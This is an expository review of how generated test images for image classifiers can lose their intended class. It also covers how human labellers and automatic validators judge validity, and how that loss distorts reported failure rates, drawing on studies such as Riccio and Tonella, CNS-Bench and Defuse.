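Asking people about every image becomes impractical when a program generates hundreds of thousands of them. Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale (2026), in *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone*, let an object detector, a program that finds and names the objects in a picture, decide whether the intended class is present. Their pipeline starts from a simple caption, such as "a photo of a dragonfly", and works in rounds:

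1. A language model proposes changes to the caption. It may add another object, change the dragonfly's appearance or change the setting, but it must keep the word "dragonfly".
2. A second language model scores how natural each caption is, and the program discards the least plausible ones.
3. An image generator makes one picture from each remaining caption.
4. The detector looks for a dragonfly, and the program discards any picture in which it finds none.
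5. A classifier, usually ResNet-50, processes the remaining pictures. The program keeps the one with the highest loss for "dragonfly" and uses its caption to start the next round.

After three rounds, the dragonfly might be perched on a teacup in front of a blurred pond, surrounded by tiny planets. Accuracy fell by about 45% on image classification and by about 23% for vision-language models answering questions about images. In one comparison, four ImageNet classifiers averaged 77.0% accuracy after one round, 49.5% after two and 24.0% after three. Images generated from the plain captions lowered accuracy by no more than 1%, so the artificial look of the images doesn't explain the fall.

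To test the detector, Sivakumar and colleagues turned it off, generated new images and showed 699 of them to seven people, about 100 each. Each person said whether they saw the intended class, the classifier's predicted class, both or neither. For 521 images, they agreed with the detector about whether the intended class was present. The detector wrongly rejected 99 images that contained the class and passed 79 that didn't.

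Sivakumar and colleagues summarise the result as 84%, which they call recall in the main text and precision in the supplement. Recall is the share of images containing the class that are kept by the detector, and precision is the share of kept images that contain the class. The counts fit precision much better, because they imply that people and the detector both accepted about 415 images and both rejected about 106. If 84% were the recall, there would be almost no images that both people and the detector rejected.

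On this reading, about one in six of the images the detector kept did not show the intended class. The detector also missed 79 of the roughly 185 images that no longer showed that class, or 43%. Only one person judged each image, so some of these apparent mistakes by the detector may be the person's.

The share of images that have lost their true class could be even higher in the finished dataset, unless the 699 images had already been through step 5. That step favours pictures with a high loss, and a good classifier should have a high loss for "dragonfly" when a picture contains no dragonfly. The step can therefore increase the proportion of pictures that the detector got wrong.

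Even when the detector finds the intended class, another answer may also be correct. If the language model adds a turtle to a scene with a dragonfly, the detector may correctly find the dragonfly while the classifier correctly names the turtle, but the benchmark counts "turtle" as wrong. Adding another object lowered accuracy more than changing the appearance or setting did. The "both" answers in the human study could show how often two answers are correct, but the published comparison with the detector doesn't count them separately.

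### Comparing an image with its name and its original

An edit can make an object gradually harder to recognise. CNS-Bench generates pictures of ImageNet classes and applies 14 kinds of change, including snow, fog and a cartoon style, at increasing strength. Enough snow or stylisation can erase the object, so Dünkel and colleagues built a filter from four measurements of similarity:

- between the changed picture and the text "a picture of a [class]", according to CLIP
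- between the changed picture and a text that names both the class and the change, also according to CLIP
- between the changed picture and the unchanged one, using CLIP's image features
- between the same two pictures, using features from DINOv2, a network trained on images without class labels

The program removes a picture if at least two of the four measurements fall below their limits. None of the measurements comes from a network trained on ImageNet, so the filter is less likely to make the same mistakes as the tested classifiers.

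To set and test the filter, Dünkel and colleagues generated 24,000 pictures with varying amounts of snow or cartoon style. They removed those that were unsatisfactory before any snow or style was added, which left about 18,000. Two people then labelled each of the 2,700 most difficult pictures as "class", "partly class" or "not class". A picture counted as out of class if either person chose "not class". If the 40% in the voting example's 60/40 image chose "not class", this rule would reject that image 64% of the time.

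The researchers used automatic checks instead of human labels for the easier pictures. They assumed a picture had kept its class if a DINOv2-based classifier and at least one of three other classifiers gave the intended label, and if the picture's CLIP similarity to the class name was high enough. This saved much work, but an invariance error that these classifiers shared could pass without anyone looking at the picture.

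The next table compares the filter with CLIP's text match alone and with the object detector from the Goldilocks Zone pipeline. The detector's figures are approximate values calculated from the counts above.

| Check | Images without the class that it removed | Images with the class that it wrongly removed |
|---|---|---|
| Object detector (Sivakumar and colleagues) | 57% | 19% |
| CLIP text match (Dünkel and colleagues) | 90% | 36% |
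| Two of four similarities (Dünkel and colleagues) | 88% | 12% |

The two studies used different images and asked people different questions, so the detector's row is only loosely comparable with the others. The two CLIP-based filters were tested on the same images, and the combined filter kept far more valid images than the other while removing almost as many out-of-class ones.

Out-of-class pictures left in a benchmark make classifiers seem less accurate than they are, and wrongly removing difficult but valid pictures makes them seem more accurate. Dünkel and colleagues saw both effects with a ResNet-50. Its measured accuracy was much too low without a filter and fell too little with the CLIP filter alone. The combined filter gave results close to those from the human-labelled set.

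The finished benchmark contains 192,168 of the 420,000 pictures generated. Two people checked each picture in a random sample of 300 and found three that were out of class, or 1%. Other automatic validators check only whether an image resembles the training data, so they can accept a clear picture of the wrong class.

### Small changes that influence people

Some of the perturbations that fool classifiers also affect people, although all these checks treat human judgement as a stable reference, at least on average. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) showed this with 38 participants. They saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a series of random patterns, and chose between two classes such as cat and dog.

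The researchers had altered the pictures to fool ten neural networks at once, changing each colour value by up to 32 steps out of 255. People made more mistakes on these pictures than on unaltered ones. They also made more mistakes than on pictures with the same perturbation added upside down, so the loss of image quality alone did not explain the effect. In another test, participants had to choose between two wrong answers, such as "cat" or "dog" for an aeroplane altered to resemble a dog. They chose the class the attack had targeted more often than chance.

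Elsayed and colleagues ask whether their edits fooled people or changed the images' true class. Their standard is the judgment of a viewer with unlimited time. Such viewers generally still saw the original class, including in a spider picture that people often mistook for a snake when it appeared briefly, so the snake answer was a human error. This standard works only while viewers with unlimited time still see the original class. Elsayed and colleagues acknowledge that a study aiming to fool those viewers would need a better standard than human labels.

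Not every study found an effect. *Representation of White- and Black-Box Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports that adversarial noise made no significant difference to people's category judgements, although brain scans showed distinctive responses to it. But a null result from a small study can't rule out a weak influence, which is also why SCOOTER needed an equivalence test.

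In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) looked for a weak influence with much larger groups and no time limit. Participants saw two almost identical versions of a photograph and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat, even if the photograph showed an omelette. One version was perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards a different class. With changes of at most 2 steps out of 255, people chose the predicted version 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A neural network not used to make the images chose it 85.3% of the time.

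The true class did not change in this experiment. When people classified single altered pictures, they made relatively few mistakes even at 16 steps. Asking people to compare two pictures can reveal a slight shift towards "cat" that doesn't change the most common label, so it is a sensitive test of whether an edit influences people but a poor test of whether it changed the class.

Gaziv and colleagues found much larger effects by using adversarially trained networks to design the perturbations. They limited the total change to an ℓ2 distance of 30, which is about 20 steps out of 255 in each colour value if spread evenly over the picture. Random noise of this size and perturbations designed with an ordinary network both barely affected how people classified photographs. With an adversarially trained network, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original class. When the perturbations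 were designed to produce a particular new class, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% for random guessing.

Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, so these viewers also had limited time. However, the effect changed little when the viewing time varied between 100 and 800 milliseconds, which makes it harder to dismiss the effect as a mistake that a slightly longer look would correct.

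By these answers, many of the edits changed the true class, and a classifier that switched to the same new class would be correct. The 90% figure can't show how many, because participants had to choose one of nine classes even if they recognised nothing, so some answers may be guesses about invalid images. The 60% who chose a specified target are stronger evidence of a class change, since guessing would rarely produce so much agreement.

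The same technique can strengthen the original class instead. *L-WISE* (2024) uses small perturbations to make pictures easier for people to classify, and asks whether the perturbations emphasise existing features or add new ones. Higher agreement among raters therefore doesn't always show that an edit left the picture's content unchanged.

These experiments treat people as a group, but the oracle can also depend on which people researchers ask. Wei and colleagues used a diffusion model to generate digits that two neural networks classified differently or that were ambiguous to one network. They collected 116,715 answers from 246 people about 19,943 of these images. Some images looked like a 3 to some people and a 5 to others. Each image received about six answers on average, too few to estimate precisely what percentage of people would choose each digit.

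Part of the disagreement reflected consistent differences between people. Wei and colleagues first trained networks on the whole group's answers, then adjusted a copy for each participant. The adjusted copies predicted their participants' answers about 5 percentage points better than the group networks did, and accuracy improved for 241 of the 246 people. The researchers then used pairs of adjusted copies to generate digits on which two particular people were predicted to disagree. The two people disagreed on these digits more often than on randomly chosen ones.

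A majority vote would still assign a class to such a digit, but a different group of raters could reverse it. Unlimited viewing time, which Elsayed and colleagues appeal to, doesn't settle these cases, because two people can look for as long as they like and still see different digits. For these images, the share of people who choose each class describes the oracle's answer better than a single label does.

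## What a misclassification means when the intended class may be lost

A test input generator produces new images meant to make a classifier fail. Nobody has labelled these images, so the generator needs another way to determine the right answer. Most generators start from a picture or description of a known class, make changes, and assume that the result still shows that class. If the classifier gives a different answer, the generator reports a failure.

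*When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) argues that testers must check that people still see the intended class before they call a failure a "true misclassification". If people don't, the classifier may be right, or it may have made a different mistake from the one reported.

### Reading a result from three labels

Let c be the intended class, h the true class that people assign to the finished image (written c(x') for edited images in the earlier formulas), and f the classifier's prediction. Suppose a generator is meant to produce a handwritten 5.

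| People see (h) | Classifier predicts (f) | Test result | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | Pass | The classifier is right |
| 5 | 6 | Failure | Sensitivity error |
| 6 | 6 | Failure | The generator lost the class and the classifier is right |
| 6 | 5 | Pass | Invariance error |
| 6 | 8 | Failure | A real error, but not the reported one |
| No digit | Any digit | Pass or failure | Invalid image with no right answer |

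When people see a 6 and the classifier predicts 6, a developer who trusts the report and adds the image to the training data as a 5 trains the classifier to make a mistake it had not made. When people see a 6 and the classifier predicts 8, the developer has found a real weakness but will wrongly look for it among the 5s. The invariance error is the easiest to overlook because testers rarely examine images that passed.

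A prediction on an invalid image is not evidence about accuracy. Riccio and Tonella distinguish validity from realism, since a heavily edited image of a dog can look unrealistic and still be recognisable as a dog.

Strictly speaking, sensitivity and invariance errors require an original image that the classifier labelled correctly. An image generated from scratch has no original, so the intended class is used instead. Some generators first make a starting picture and check that the classifier assigns it the intended class, but they do not check whether people agree. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco, 2026) shows a starting picture that the classifier accepted but people rejected as an example of its class. After the generator made the picture more typical, people accepted it and the classifier's answer changed. Comparing the two predictions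 would suggest that the classifier went from a right answer to a wrong one, although the starting picture was not a valid example of the class.

Riccio and Tonella asked their raters whether each ImageNet picture showed the expected class, the class the classifier had predicted, another real-world object, or no real-world object. For a reported failure, the first answer indicates a sensitivity error, the second a correct prediction, the third a different error, and the fourth an invalid image. The label preservation rate measures how often people chose the expected class, but not how often the classifier was right about the other valid images.

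### How far the reported failure rate can be wrong

Counting an error whenever the classifier's output differs from the intended class amounts to applying the corrupted-instance definition of error to generated images. *TRAIL* (2025) uses the same definition. It adapts a diffusion model to each photograph and relies on a penalty for pixel differences to keep the result close to the original.

Suppose that all the images are valid. The reported failure rate is P(f ≠ c), the share of images whose prediction differs from the intended class, and the true error rate is P(f ≠ h). Images whose prediction differs from both c and h count towards both rates, so they cancel when we subtract one from the other:

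P(f ≠ c) − P(f ≠ h) = P(f = h ≠ c) − P(f = c ≠ h)

On the right, P(f = h ≠ c) is the share of images that lost their intended class and that the classifier classified correctly. The test wrongly counts these as failures. P(f = c ≠ h) is the share of images with invariance errors, which the test misses.

For example, suppose a generator makes 100 valid images, of which 60 keep their class and 40 change.

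| Images | Number | Reported failures | True errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class kept, classifier right | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Class kept, classifier wrong | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Class changed, classifier gives the new class | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Class changed, classifier gives the intended class | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Class changed, classifier gives a third class | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **100** | **47** | **25** |

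Of the 47 failures the test reports, 17 are real errors and 30 are not. The test also misses 8 invariance errors, so the classifier made 25 errors in total, 22 fewer than the test reports.

The bias can also favour a classifier. A more rigid one might make the same 15 mistakes on the first 60 images but assign the intended class to 33 of the 40 changed images, the new class to 5 and a third class to 2. Its reported failure rate would be 22%, but its true error rate would be 50%. By the usual count it would look much better than the first classifier, although it would make twice as many errors.

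The test could be unsound even if the two rates were equal. If the first classifier had given the new class for 19 of the changed images, the intended class for another 19 and a third class for 2, both rates would be 36%. But 19 of the 36 reported failures would be false, and the test would miss 19 real errors.

This calculation must exclude invalid images because they have no true class. If the generator also produces 10 scribbles and the classifier gives the intended class for only one of them, the reported failure rate rises from 47% to 51% (56 of 110). The nine extra failures don't measure how well the classifier recognises digits.

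*ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017) shows how much human judgement can change an error rate. Five people judged each adversarial photograph together with the network's prediction, and their judgements lowered the network's error rate from 92.04% by the original labels to 76.78%. Some photographs supported more than one answer. In one, the network relied on a red cross to label a jeep as an ambulance. However, showing people the prediction may have encouraged them to accept it. Like the correction by Bartoldson and colleagues, this one can only remove false failures.

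### Keeping only the failures

Many generators save an image only if the classifier's prediction differs from the intended class. Riccio and Tonella describe such images as misclassified "by construction". In the example with 100 images, this filter keeps the 47 reported failures and discards the other 53, including all 8 invariance errors.

The filter also keeps a disproportionate share of the generator's mistakes. Before filtering, 40% of the images had lost their intended class. Of the 47 that remain, 32 (68%) have lost it. The label preservation rate therefore falls from 60% to 32%, although the generator has not changed.

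A better classifier lowers the share of saved images that show the intended class. If it misclassified only 3 of the 60 images that kept their class, instead of 15, the filter would save 35 images, and only 3 of them would show the intended class, for a label preservation rate of 9%. Riccio and Tonella found a similar pattern in an earlier human study, where failure-inducing images were more likely to be invalid when the program had generated them for a high-quality classifier. A low label preservation rate can therefore result from a strong classifier as well as a poor generator, so comparisons between generators should use the same classifier.

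In the saved collection, P(f = c ≠ h) is always zero. Relabelling these images can show how many failures are false, but not how many invariance errors the filter discarded. To estimate that number, people must also label a random sample of the discarded images. In the example, about 15% of such a sample (8 of 53) would be invariance errors.

### Scores for different purposes

A single failure rate mixes up how well the classifier performs and how well the generator works. The same 100 images can answer several separate questions:

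| What the score measures | Images included | What to count | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity errors | Valid, class kept (h = c) | f ≠ c | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Invariance errors | Valid, class changed (h ≠ c) | f = c | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| All classification errors | All valid images | f ≠ h | 25 of 100 (25%) |
| Label preservation | All valid images | h = c | 60 of 100 (60%) |

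Researchers also need a generator's validity rate, the share of all its images to which people can assign a class. For images that changed class, they may want to count third-class predictions as well as invariance errors. The classifier misclassified 10 of the 40 changed images, making 8 invariance errors and 2 third-class predictions.

Separate averages are not enough to reconstruct these scores. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) describes HyNeA, a generator that steers a diffusion model towards a chosen wrong prediction. The goal is to generate images on which the classifier and the oracle disagree, but the paper's misclassification rate counts only changes from the classifier's initial prediction. Human raters separately judge whether each image keeps its class, and an ambiguity score records how often they answer "Unsure".

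The human score helps distinguish real failures from changes of class only if researchers match the two results image by image. In the example, 47% of the images are reported failures and 60% keep their class. Multiplying these figures gives about 28% as the share of sensitivity errors, but the correct share is 15%. The multiplication is valid only if changes of class and changes of prediction are unrelated, and a reasonable classifier changes its prediction more often when the class has changed. With only the two averages, researchers can conclude that the share is between 7% and 47%.

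Researchers who want to find faults also care about cost. Merabishvili and colleagues studied truncation, which moves a latent code w towards the average code w̄:

w' = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

A lower ψ makes the images more typical and less varied. Each setting contributed 25 MNIST images on which the prediction had changed, so a raw count of failures would have shown no difference between settings. Two assessors accepted 11 of the 25 images as valid examples of their source class without truncation, and 20 of the 25 at ψ = 0.6. An adaptive method, which lowered ψ step by step for each starting code, produced 15 confirmed faults from 161 codes, compared with 20 from 455 at the fixed setting.

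The adaptive method therefore found more confirmed faults per code, even though a smaller share of its reported failures was real. This saved computing, because people looked only at the 25 images with changed predictions in each case, although Merabishvili and colleagues call it a saving in human effort. The fixed setting gave more confirmed faults for the same amount of labelling.

### Relabelling images and retraining

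An image that has lost its class is a poor test of stability, but it can still be useful training data if someone gives it the right label. Slack, Rauschmayr and Kenthapadi (2021), in *Defuse*, present a method for finding and correcting groups of similar errors:

1. A generative model turns each training image into a latent code, adds a little random noise, and makes a new image from the result. The program saves the image if the prediction differs from the original training label.
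2. A clustering program groups the latent codes of the saved images. One group might contain thin 6s that the classifier reads as 1s.
3. The program generates ten new images from each group, and five people label each image. The options include "None of the above", and the researchers discard images with that label.
4. If the people's labels differ from the predictions for more than half of the labelled images, the group counts as a real weakness. Its most common human label becomes the label for every image in the group.
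5. The classifier trains further on the original data and on 256 new images from each accepted group.

People assign the final label, so the images don't have to keep their original class. If a 5 has turned into a 6 and the classifier predicts 8, the method can add the image to the training data as a 6. If the classifier correctly predicts 6, the image is evidence against treating the group as a weakness.

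The human check removed most groups. People confirmed 19 of 44 groups for MNIST and 6 of 32 for photographed house numbers. Slack and colleagues judged the German traffic signs themselves, because the task requires knowledge of 43 kinds of sign, and accepted 8 of 38 groups. The rejected groups had not necessarily lost their class, because the ten images were new and the classifier may have classified many of them correctly.

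| Dataset | Accuracy on accepted groups, before → after | Accuracy on ordinary test images, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 29.1% → 96.4% | 98.3% → 99.1% |
| House numbers | 31.2% → 99.9% | 93.2% → 92.8% |
| Traffic signs | 27.8% → 85.6% | 98.7% → 97.7% |

Retraining on individually labelled adversarial images, without generating more from each group, raised accuracy on the accepted groups to only 58.3% for MNIST and 65.4% for house numbers. But Defuse's test images came from the same groups as its extra training images and had the same group labels. Defuse's high scores show that the classifier learned those labels, and a wrong label would have affected both training and testing.

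Some of the labels were uncertain. For house numbers, an average of 66.6% of annotators chose the majority label for images in the accepted groups, compared with 83.2% in the other groups. Many of the errors that Defuse corrected were therefore on images that people also found difficult. Defuse also has the selection problem described earlier, because its first step discards images that have changed class but still receive their original label. A version meant to correct invariance errors would also need people to label some of those images.

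### Testing the border between two classes

Boundary testing looks for images for which a classifier can barely choose between two classes. An image near the border between 5 and 6 doesn't have to remain a clear 5, so the test hasn't failed just because the image has lost its original class.

Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*, built a generator called Mimicry for this purpose. It makes an image of the starting class, takes the classifier's second most likely class as the target, and makes an image of that class too. It then blends the latent codes of the two images, with a separate weight for each layer of the code. An evolutionary algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce

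|p₁ − p₂| / (p₁ + p₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the classifier's probabilities for the two classes. The value is zero when they are equal. With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1, it is about 0.78. The final prediction may fall on either side of the border, so whether f equals c says little about the quality of the test.

Two of Mimicry's scores use only the classifier. Boundary distance measures how far the predicted probabilities are from an even split between the two classes. The escape ratio is the share of images whose top two predictions no longer include the starting class. People then name every class they recognise, which shows how often they see the starting class, the target class or any class at all.

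| Dataset | People saw starting class | People saw target class | People saw any class in the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 46.0% | 42.2% | 96.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 47.0% | 8.9% | 80.3% |
| ImageNet (ten classes) | 18.8% | 6.4% | 71.1% |

On MNIST, people's answers split almost evenly, as we would expect if the classifier's border were close to the human one. But a set of images containing half clear 5s and half clear 6s would give the same averages, so researchers also need the answers for each image. On CIFAR-10, people saw the starting class far more often than the target. This suggests the classifier's border often lies too close to the starting class, as it would for a classifier prone to sensitivity errors. If people had mostly seen the target, the border would lie too far into the target class, which is the pattern for invariance errors.

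On ImageNet, people usually saw neither of the two classes, although the classifier was nearly undecided between them. A blend of a shark and a hen may not look much like either. These images don't show where people would draw a border between the classes. The human evidence is also limited to ten Mimicry images per dataset and about 20 usable participants for each.

Merabishvili and colleagues built on Mimicry but asked people only whether an image was a valid example of its source class. This question is suitable for finding sensitivity errors but too narrow for boundary testing, because "no" could mean that the image is a clear example of the target class, ambiguous or invalid.

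### Whether a near miss counts as a failure

Even when an image has kept its class, some wrong answers are worse than others. Zhao, Dang and Larson (2022), in *The Importance of Image Interpretation*, propose counting only semantic mismatches, meaning predictions unrelated to the correct label. For an image of a mug, they would count "turnip" as a failure but not "cup".

Their proposal also helps when the full list of labels is unknown, as it was when they attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service. If the service answers "dog" for a basenji, it may have no label for the breed, so counting "dog" as an error would make little sense. A human judge therefore counted an attack as successful only if none of the service's top ten answers belonged to a broader category of the correct label.

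The judge spent 27 hours examining 400 photographs and three attacked versions of each. Without any attack, 31.5% of the photographs counted as failures for object detection and 9.75% for general labelling. The strongest attack raised these figures to 62.5% and 35.0%, so the higher figures don't measure how many failures the attack caused. Results from a single judge also can't show how often other people would disagree about which labels are related.

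People seem likely to disagree about whether a predicted label is related to the original, because that depends on what the classifier is for. Zhao and colleagues discuss a photograph labelled "espresso" for which the service returned "tableware". The two labels are unrelated if the coffee matters, but related if the cup does. Someone who alters a bedroom photograph to hide that it was taken at home would gain nothing from the prediction "living room", so a stricter rule for what counts as unrelated would suit that case.

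The choice of rule can greatly affect an attack's success rate. Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, analysed 289,244 successful transfers of adversarial images from one network to another. In about 71% of them, the wrong answer was already among the five most likely classes for the original photograph. For pictures of canines, 84.6% of the wrong answers were other canines. ImageNet has 130 canine classes, so a wrong answer chosen at random would be another canine only about 13% of the time. Under a rule that ignored mistakes between canine classes, most of the successful attacks on canine pictures would no longer count.

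Ozbulak and colleagues ask whether confusing two brown dog breeds should count as much as misreading a road sign. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025) counts every misclassification because any of them could be harmful in a critical application. In an example from Defuse, a classifier mistook some 50 km/h signs for 80 km/h signs. Drivers would want this error counted, but a rule based on broad categories could excuse it because both signs are speed limits.

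The difference in meaning between two classes is also a poor measure of how understandable it is to confuse them. *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"* (2020) reports cases of a network confusing categories with similar visual patterns but very different meanings. Such a mistake might be serious for the user and still have a simple visual cause.

Measuring semantic mismatch against the intended label does not solve the problem of a lost class. If a generator turns a mug into a turnip, the correct prediction "turnip" would count as a serious failure, while the wrong prediction "cup" would count as acceptable. Researchers need to establish the image's true class first and then judge how seriously the prediction differs from it. This matters most for closely related classes, such as dog breeds, where a fairly small edit may change the true class.

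## How often generated tests lose their intended class

When researchers asked people to check images from test generators, people judged that between 9% and 100% of the images kept their intended class, depending on the generator and the kind of image.

### Five generators on three datasets

Riccio and Tonella compared five generators, which edit images in three different ways:

- **Pixels:** DeepXplore covers parts of an existing picture with small patches or changes its brightness, and DLFuzz adds faint noise.
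- **Generative models:** Sinvad adds a random number to one latent variable at a time. Feature Perturbations alters the output of a generative model's first layers, which control large features of the picture.
- **Line drawings:** DeepJanus converts a digit into a drawing with movable control points, shifts the points, and turns the drawing back into pixels.

Each generator produced 100 handwritten digits and 100 photographed house numbers, all meant to show a 5. Every generator except DeepJanus also produced 20 ImageNet pictures meant to show a pizza. DeepJanus produced none because Riccio and Tonella found no good line-drawing format for photographs. The classifier had misclassified every image.

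Two of the study's 220 Mechanical Turk workers assessed each image. An image counted as valid if both assigned it one of the task's classes, and Riccio and Tonella discarded images whose validity the two disagreed on. In the table, "valid" is the share of remaining images that were valid, and "class kept" is the label preservation rate, the share of valid images that kept their intended class.

| Generator | Digits: valid | Digits: class kept | House numbers: valid | House numbers: class kept | Pizzas: valid | Pizzas: class kept |
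|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81% | 92% | 77% | 79% | 90% | 94% |
| DLFuzz | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% | 100% | 95% |
| Sinvad | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% | 60% | 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99% | 54% | 81% | 46% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepJanus | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% | – | – |

Rates of validity and label preservation can differ widely. For Sinvad's house numbers, the two assessors agreed about validity on 74 of the 100 images and accepted 67 as house numbers, but only about 6 of those 67 still showed a 5, the intended class. Most of the others recognisably showed a different digit.

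On average, the five generators kept the intended class in about 38% of valid house-number images, compared with 79% for handwritten digits. Riccio and Tonella suggest that Sinvad did badly because it puts no limits on the generative model's internal values. Feature Perturbations keeps those values within the range seen in training and preserved the class much more often on house numbers.

That can't be the whole explanation, because DLFuzz has no generative model and still kept the class in only half of its house numbers. Faint noise rarely turns a 5 into another digit. The house numbers are small, blurry photographs that sometimes include parts of neighbouring digits, so people may disagree with the official label before any edit. Riccio and Tonella report no label preservation rate for unaltered photographs, so it is hard to tell how much of the loss the generators caused.

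The study used only 5s and pizzas, and the results might have been quite different for 1s, which Song and colleagues' generator often turned into other digits. The pizza figures also come from very few images. Sinvad's 83% is five pizzas out of six valid images, because the assessors disagreed about 10 of its 20 images and rejected four more.

DeepXplore produced invalid digits because its brightness effect sometimes made the whole picture almost white or almost black. Riccio and Tonella recommend limiting the total distance from the original picture, because small changes can add up even when each one is limited separately.

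### Checking validity with an autoencoder

Having two people label each image is too much work when a generator makes thousands of images, so some testers use an automatic validator. Riccio and Tonella tried two, SelfOracle and DAIV, which both use a variational autoencoder trained on the same images as the classifier. The autoencoder compresses and rebuilds each image. It rebuilds familiar kinds well and unfamiliar kinds badly, so the validator rejects an image if the reconstruction is too poor.

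The two validators set their limits differently. SelfOracle fits a Gamma distribution to the reconstruction errors on the training images, and the tester then chooses what share of ordinary images the validator may wrongly reject, which was 0.01% in this study. DAIV also accounts for the autoencoder's uncertainty about each pixel, and it needs a second collection of images that are clearly invalid for the task. The study used clothing pictures for handwritten digits and celebrity faces for ImageNet. DAIV picks the limit that best separates the two collections.

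On average, the validators agreed with people about validity 78% of the time. The detailed counts are much less encouraging:

- People judged 19 of the handwritten digits invalid, and both validators accepted all 19.
- Both validators accepted every ImageNet picture. Their average agreement of 87% with people is therefore what a program would score if it accepted everything.
- SelfOracle rejected 75 of DeepJanus's 76 house numbers, although people found 46 of the 76 valid. DeepJanus draws house numbers in black and white, which makes them unlike the training photographs.

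Neither validator can detect a change of class, because neither compares the image with its intended label. If a generator turns a 5 into a clear 6, the autoencoder can rebuild it accurately because it was trained on thousands of 6s. Both validators accepted all of Sinvad's house numbers, even though only 9% of the valid ones had kept their class. DAIV accepted only 37% of DLFuzz's handwritten digits, of which 99% had kept their class. Those digits had faint noise in the background, while the training images had pure black backgrounds.

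A tester who filtered these two collections with DAIV would have kept the images with the wrong class and thrown away most of the good ones. Riccio and Tonella suggest training validators on slightly noisy images and adding information from human judgements. They also propose combining the two kinds of generator. A generative model would produce a new picture, a validator would check it, and a pixel-level tool would then make small changes that cause a misclassification. If a person also labelled the picture before those changes were made, the tester would know which class they should preserve.

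### One search with three kinds of generative model

The five generators differ in both how they search and how they edit, so their results don't show which difference causes the loss of class. In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) used the same search with three kinds of generative model: a variational autoencoder, a generative adversarial network (GAN) and the diffusion model Stable Diffusion. They tried to create 100 starting pictures with each model for each of five tasks.

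The search is a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps the best candidates and combines them:

1. Generate a picture from a latent code. If the classifier does not give it the intended class, skip it.
2. Make 25 slightly different copies of the code by adding random noise, and generate a picture from each.
3. For each picture, subtract the classifier's highest probability for any other class from its probability for the intended class. If the result is below zero, the classifier has changed its answer, so save the picture and stop.
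4. Otherwise, keep the ten codes with the lowest results. Fill the remaining places by joining parts of two of these codes and adding more noise, without letting any value leave the range seen in training.
5. Double the noise if the best result has not improved, and reset it if it has. Repeat for up to 250 rounds.

Step 3 does not distinguish a misclassified image of a pizza from an image that no longer shows a pizza, so the search relies on the generative model to keep the image in its intended class. The GAN receives the class as an input, and Stable Diffusion receives it in a text prompt. The autoencoder is not given the class, but it starts from a real test image.

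Stable Diffusion has a setting that controls how closely a picture follows its prompt. Maryam and colleagues set it to 3.5 for the starting pictures and 1.4 during the search. The prompt therefore had less influence while the search pushed the picture towards another class, which may have made the intended class easier to lose.

Two people again assessed each image, and 364 people took part in total. The next table gives the counts for the larger of two initial noise settings. Each cell shows the number of misclassified images, the number that both people considered valid, and the number of those valid images that kept the intended class.

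| Task | Autoencoder | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99 → 73 → 36 | 96 → 67 → 42 | 87 → 35 → 12 |
| House numbers | 66 → 26 → 8 | 83 → 30 → 15 | 95 → 22 → 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 39 → 12 → 4 | 69 → 22 → 5 | 87 → 54 → 37 |
| Teddy bears | 14 → 14 → 9 | 85 → 71 → 23 | 87 → 82 → 46 |
| Pizzas | 25 → 20 → 15 | 99 → 86 → 44 | 73 → 73 → 63 |

The diffusion model's house numbers lost their intended class much more often than its pizzas did. For house numbers, the classifier recognised the intended digit in 95 of the 100 starting pictures, and the search changed the classifier's answer on all 95 in an average of 13 rounds. People found 22 of the results valid, and only 4 still showed the intended digit. For pizzas, the classifier accepted 73 starting pictures, and the search again succeeded on all of them in about 13 rounds. People found all 73 results valid and still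 saw a pizza in 63.

The pizza test produced 63 confirmed sensitivity errors and the house-number test only 4, even though the house-number test did better by the usual count of failures, with 95 against 73.

Several things could explain the difference. A small change to one stroke can turn a digit into another digit, whereas few small changes turn a pizza into a different food. People judging the ImageNet pictures could also answer "another real-world object", so a picture could count as recognisable without showing one of a few listed classes. And the ImageNet classifier was less accurate than the house-number classifier (75% versus 95.2%), so it was probably easier to fool without changing the class. That last explanation is incomplete, though, because the teddy bear tests used the same ImageNet classifier and only 46 of the diffusion model's 87 images kept their class.

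Across both noise settings, the search reported 1,819 misclassifications. People agreed that 1,177 of these images were valid, and 634 had kept the intended class. About 35% of the reported failures were therefore confirmed sensitivity errors. This pooled figure gives more weight to the tasks and models that produced more images, but it is a better guide than the failure count alone.

The GAN produced the most class-preserving failures for handwritten digits and house numbers at the larger noise setting, and the diffusion model produced the most for the other three tasks. The paper's text says that the diffusion model preserved up to 32 times as many labels as the GAN on CIFAR-10, but the counts are 37 for the diffusion model and 5 for the GAN, or about seven times as many.

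More noise made the search much faster, and the share of valid images that kept their class barely changed overall, from 55% at the smaller setting to 53% at the larger one. But for the diffusion model's house numbers, it fell from 15 of 26 valid images to 4 of 22, even though the larger setting found 29 more failures.

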